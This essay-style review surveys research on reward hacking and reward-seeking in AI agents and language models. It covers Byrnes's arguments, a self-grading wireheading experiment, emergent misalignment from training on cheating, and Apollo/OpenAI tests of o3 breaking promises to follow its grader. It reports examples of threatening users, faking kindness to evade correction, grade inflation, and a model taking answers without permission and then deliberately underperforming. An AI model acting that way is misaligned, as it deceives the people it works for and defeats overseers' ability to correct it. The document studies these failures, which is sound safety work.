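In 2025 the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed building agents of roughly the kind Byrnes worries about, which would learn mostly from their own experience. A neural network would calculate the reward from measurements of the world. If a user asked to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would be gradually adjusted using the user's reported satisfaction. Silver suggested that such a system could have human well-being as its overall goal, and that it would change course if making too many paperclips began to distress people.

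This closely resembles an outcome-value model that developers keep updating with fresh labels. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that an agent could score well on any reward of this kind by doing something dangerous. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. If the reward includes satisfaction, the agent could threaten the user into reporting satisfaction. In his view, adjusting the mixture of measurements doesn't help if every possible mixture is unsafe.

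Byrnes adds that ordinary debugging would conceal the problem for a long time. Developers train an agent, switch it off when it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. This works well until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. After that, an agent that behaves well may just be waiting for a chance to misbehave. Byrnes expects such agents to fake kindness. He accepts that kind behaviour in today's language models is some evidence of real kindness, since they inherit much of their behaviour from people.

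Byrnes's examples show that the rewards have exploits, but an agent will pursue them only if it comes to want them. He acknowledges that an agent's aims might depart from its reward, just as many people refuse an addictive drug that their brains would reward because they value other things. He doesn't find this reassuring, since developers would have even less idea what such an agent wanted. He thinks a solution probably exists but says nobody has one yet.

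### Rewards that look inside the agent

Tyre's difficulty over how far an agent should generalise reappears in Byrnes's later *Reward Function Design* (2025), which describes training as gradually shaping an agent's desires to fit the reward. If training goes on too long, the desires also fit the reward's mistakes. Developers could stop early, but then the agent's desires would depend on accidents in the order of its experience, and nobody would know how they would extend to new situations. Byrnes thinks stopping after a set time is too crude, and has no neat answer.

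Byrnes looks for one in human social feelings. Suppose an all-powerful being offers to buy your spouse a bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a distant planet full of happy aliens. You would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. He thinks this is partly because the brain's rewards respond to thoughts as well as to events. People get a small reward from imagining that their friends would approve of what they are doing, even when nobody is watching.

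An AI reward modelled on this would use information about what the agent was thinking, much as Christiano's informed oversight would. If that information was right, the reward could distinguish a rule-follower from an agent that expects not to get caught. But training would also favour any thoughts that the reward wrongly scored as good. Byrnes concedes he has not yet explained exactly why his own argument would not apply to such rewards.

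### Experiments on exploitable rewards

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two small language models grade each of their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition that grade was the reward, which gave the model direct control over it. In theory, the model's best strategy is to give itself full marks every time. If honest work earns at most 0.2 per round, this gains at least 0.8 more.

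Models rewarded according to their own grades learned to inflate them. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, summarised news articles this way, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. A copy trained with an external grader had a reward and measured quality of about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, its grades exceeded its true scores by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they set the reward. So more than half of the inflation in this task was ordinary overconfidence. In arithmetic and in judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answers are clear, there was almost no inflation when the grades didn't affect the reward.

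This shows that training will reinforce a direct route to reward if one is available, but giving high marks is such a simple habit that it is little evidence of the model's aims. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right.

More worryingly, learning to exploit one reward could make a model behave worse in unrelated ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this by training GPT-4o and o3-mini on examples of cheating in programming tasks. Every model scored 0% on the main test for broadly harmful behaviour. The models trained on cheating were substantially more deceptive on three other sets of questions, except that o3-mini showed no such increase in inventing facts. In GPT-4o, the training also strengthened an internal feature that was even more active in broadly misaligned models. These results suggest that bad habits spread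 only to a limited extent, well short of the hidden ambitions Byrnes describes, although a test of visible answers could miss an agent that was hiding its aims.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of Wentworth's prediction. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers when it believes the two disagree. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They changed the models' beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test.

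Each copy then did a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, one saved early in reinforcement learning and one saved late.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
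| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, even when it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. Across 14 programming tests, the grader's preferences about coding style also influenced the model more as training went on. The effect changed little during training when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, so it is unlikely that the later versions were just more responsive to the documents. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

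These results fit Wentworth's prediction well. But the same late model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If an agent of this kind believed its grader was an accurate outcome-value model, it might behave well for as long as it expected to be graded, but its behavior without a grader is much less certain.

The o3 run trained for capability and included no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the product OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests. Nor does the method rule out pretence. In some runs, models recognised the setup as a test and sided with the user or the company because they thought the test rewarded it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic in which a model obtained the answers to a problem without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious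 if anyone checks". Byrnes expects rewards for visible behaviour to teach something close to this, but a single case cannot show how common it is.

The experiments also don't establish why a model follows its grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or because approval protects some other goal from being changed by further training. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward, and carry different risks. The o3 results are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's view, because the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it thought earned reward. They don't show that o3 would seize control of the reward itself, because the promise test didn't give it that option.

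None of these experiments trained an agent on a broad model of human value, and that breadth could matter a great deal. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a task-specific trick only on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. Turner made a similar point in 2022. An outcome-value model is meant to serve many tasks, so training on it might encourage this kind of reasoning. But if that model were accurate, concern for the people affected would also earn reward in every task.
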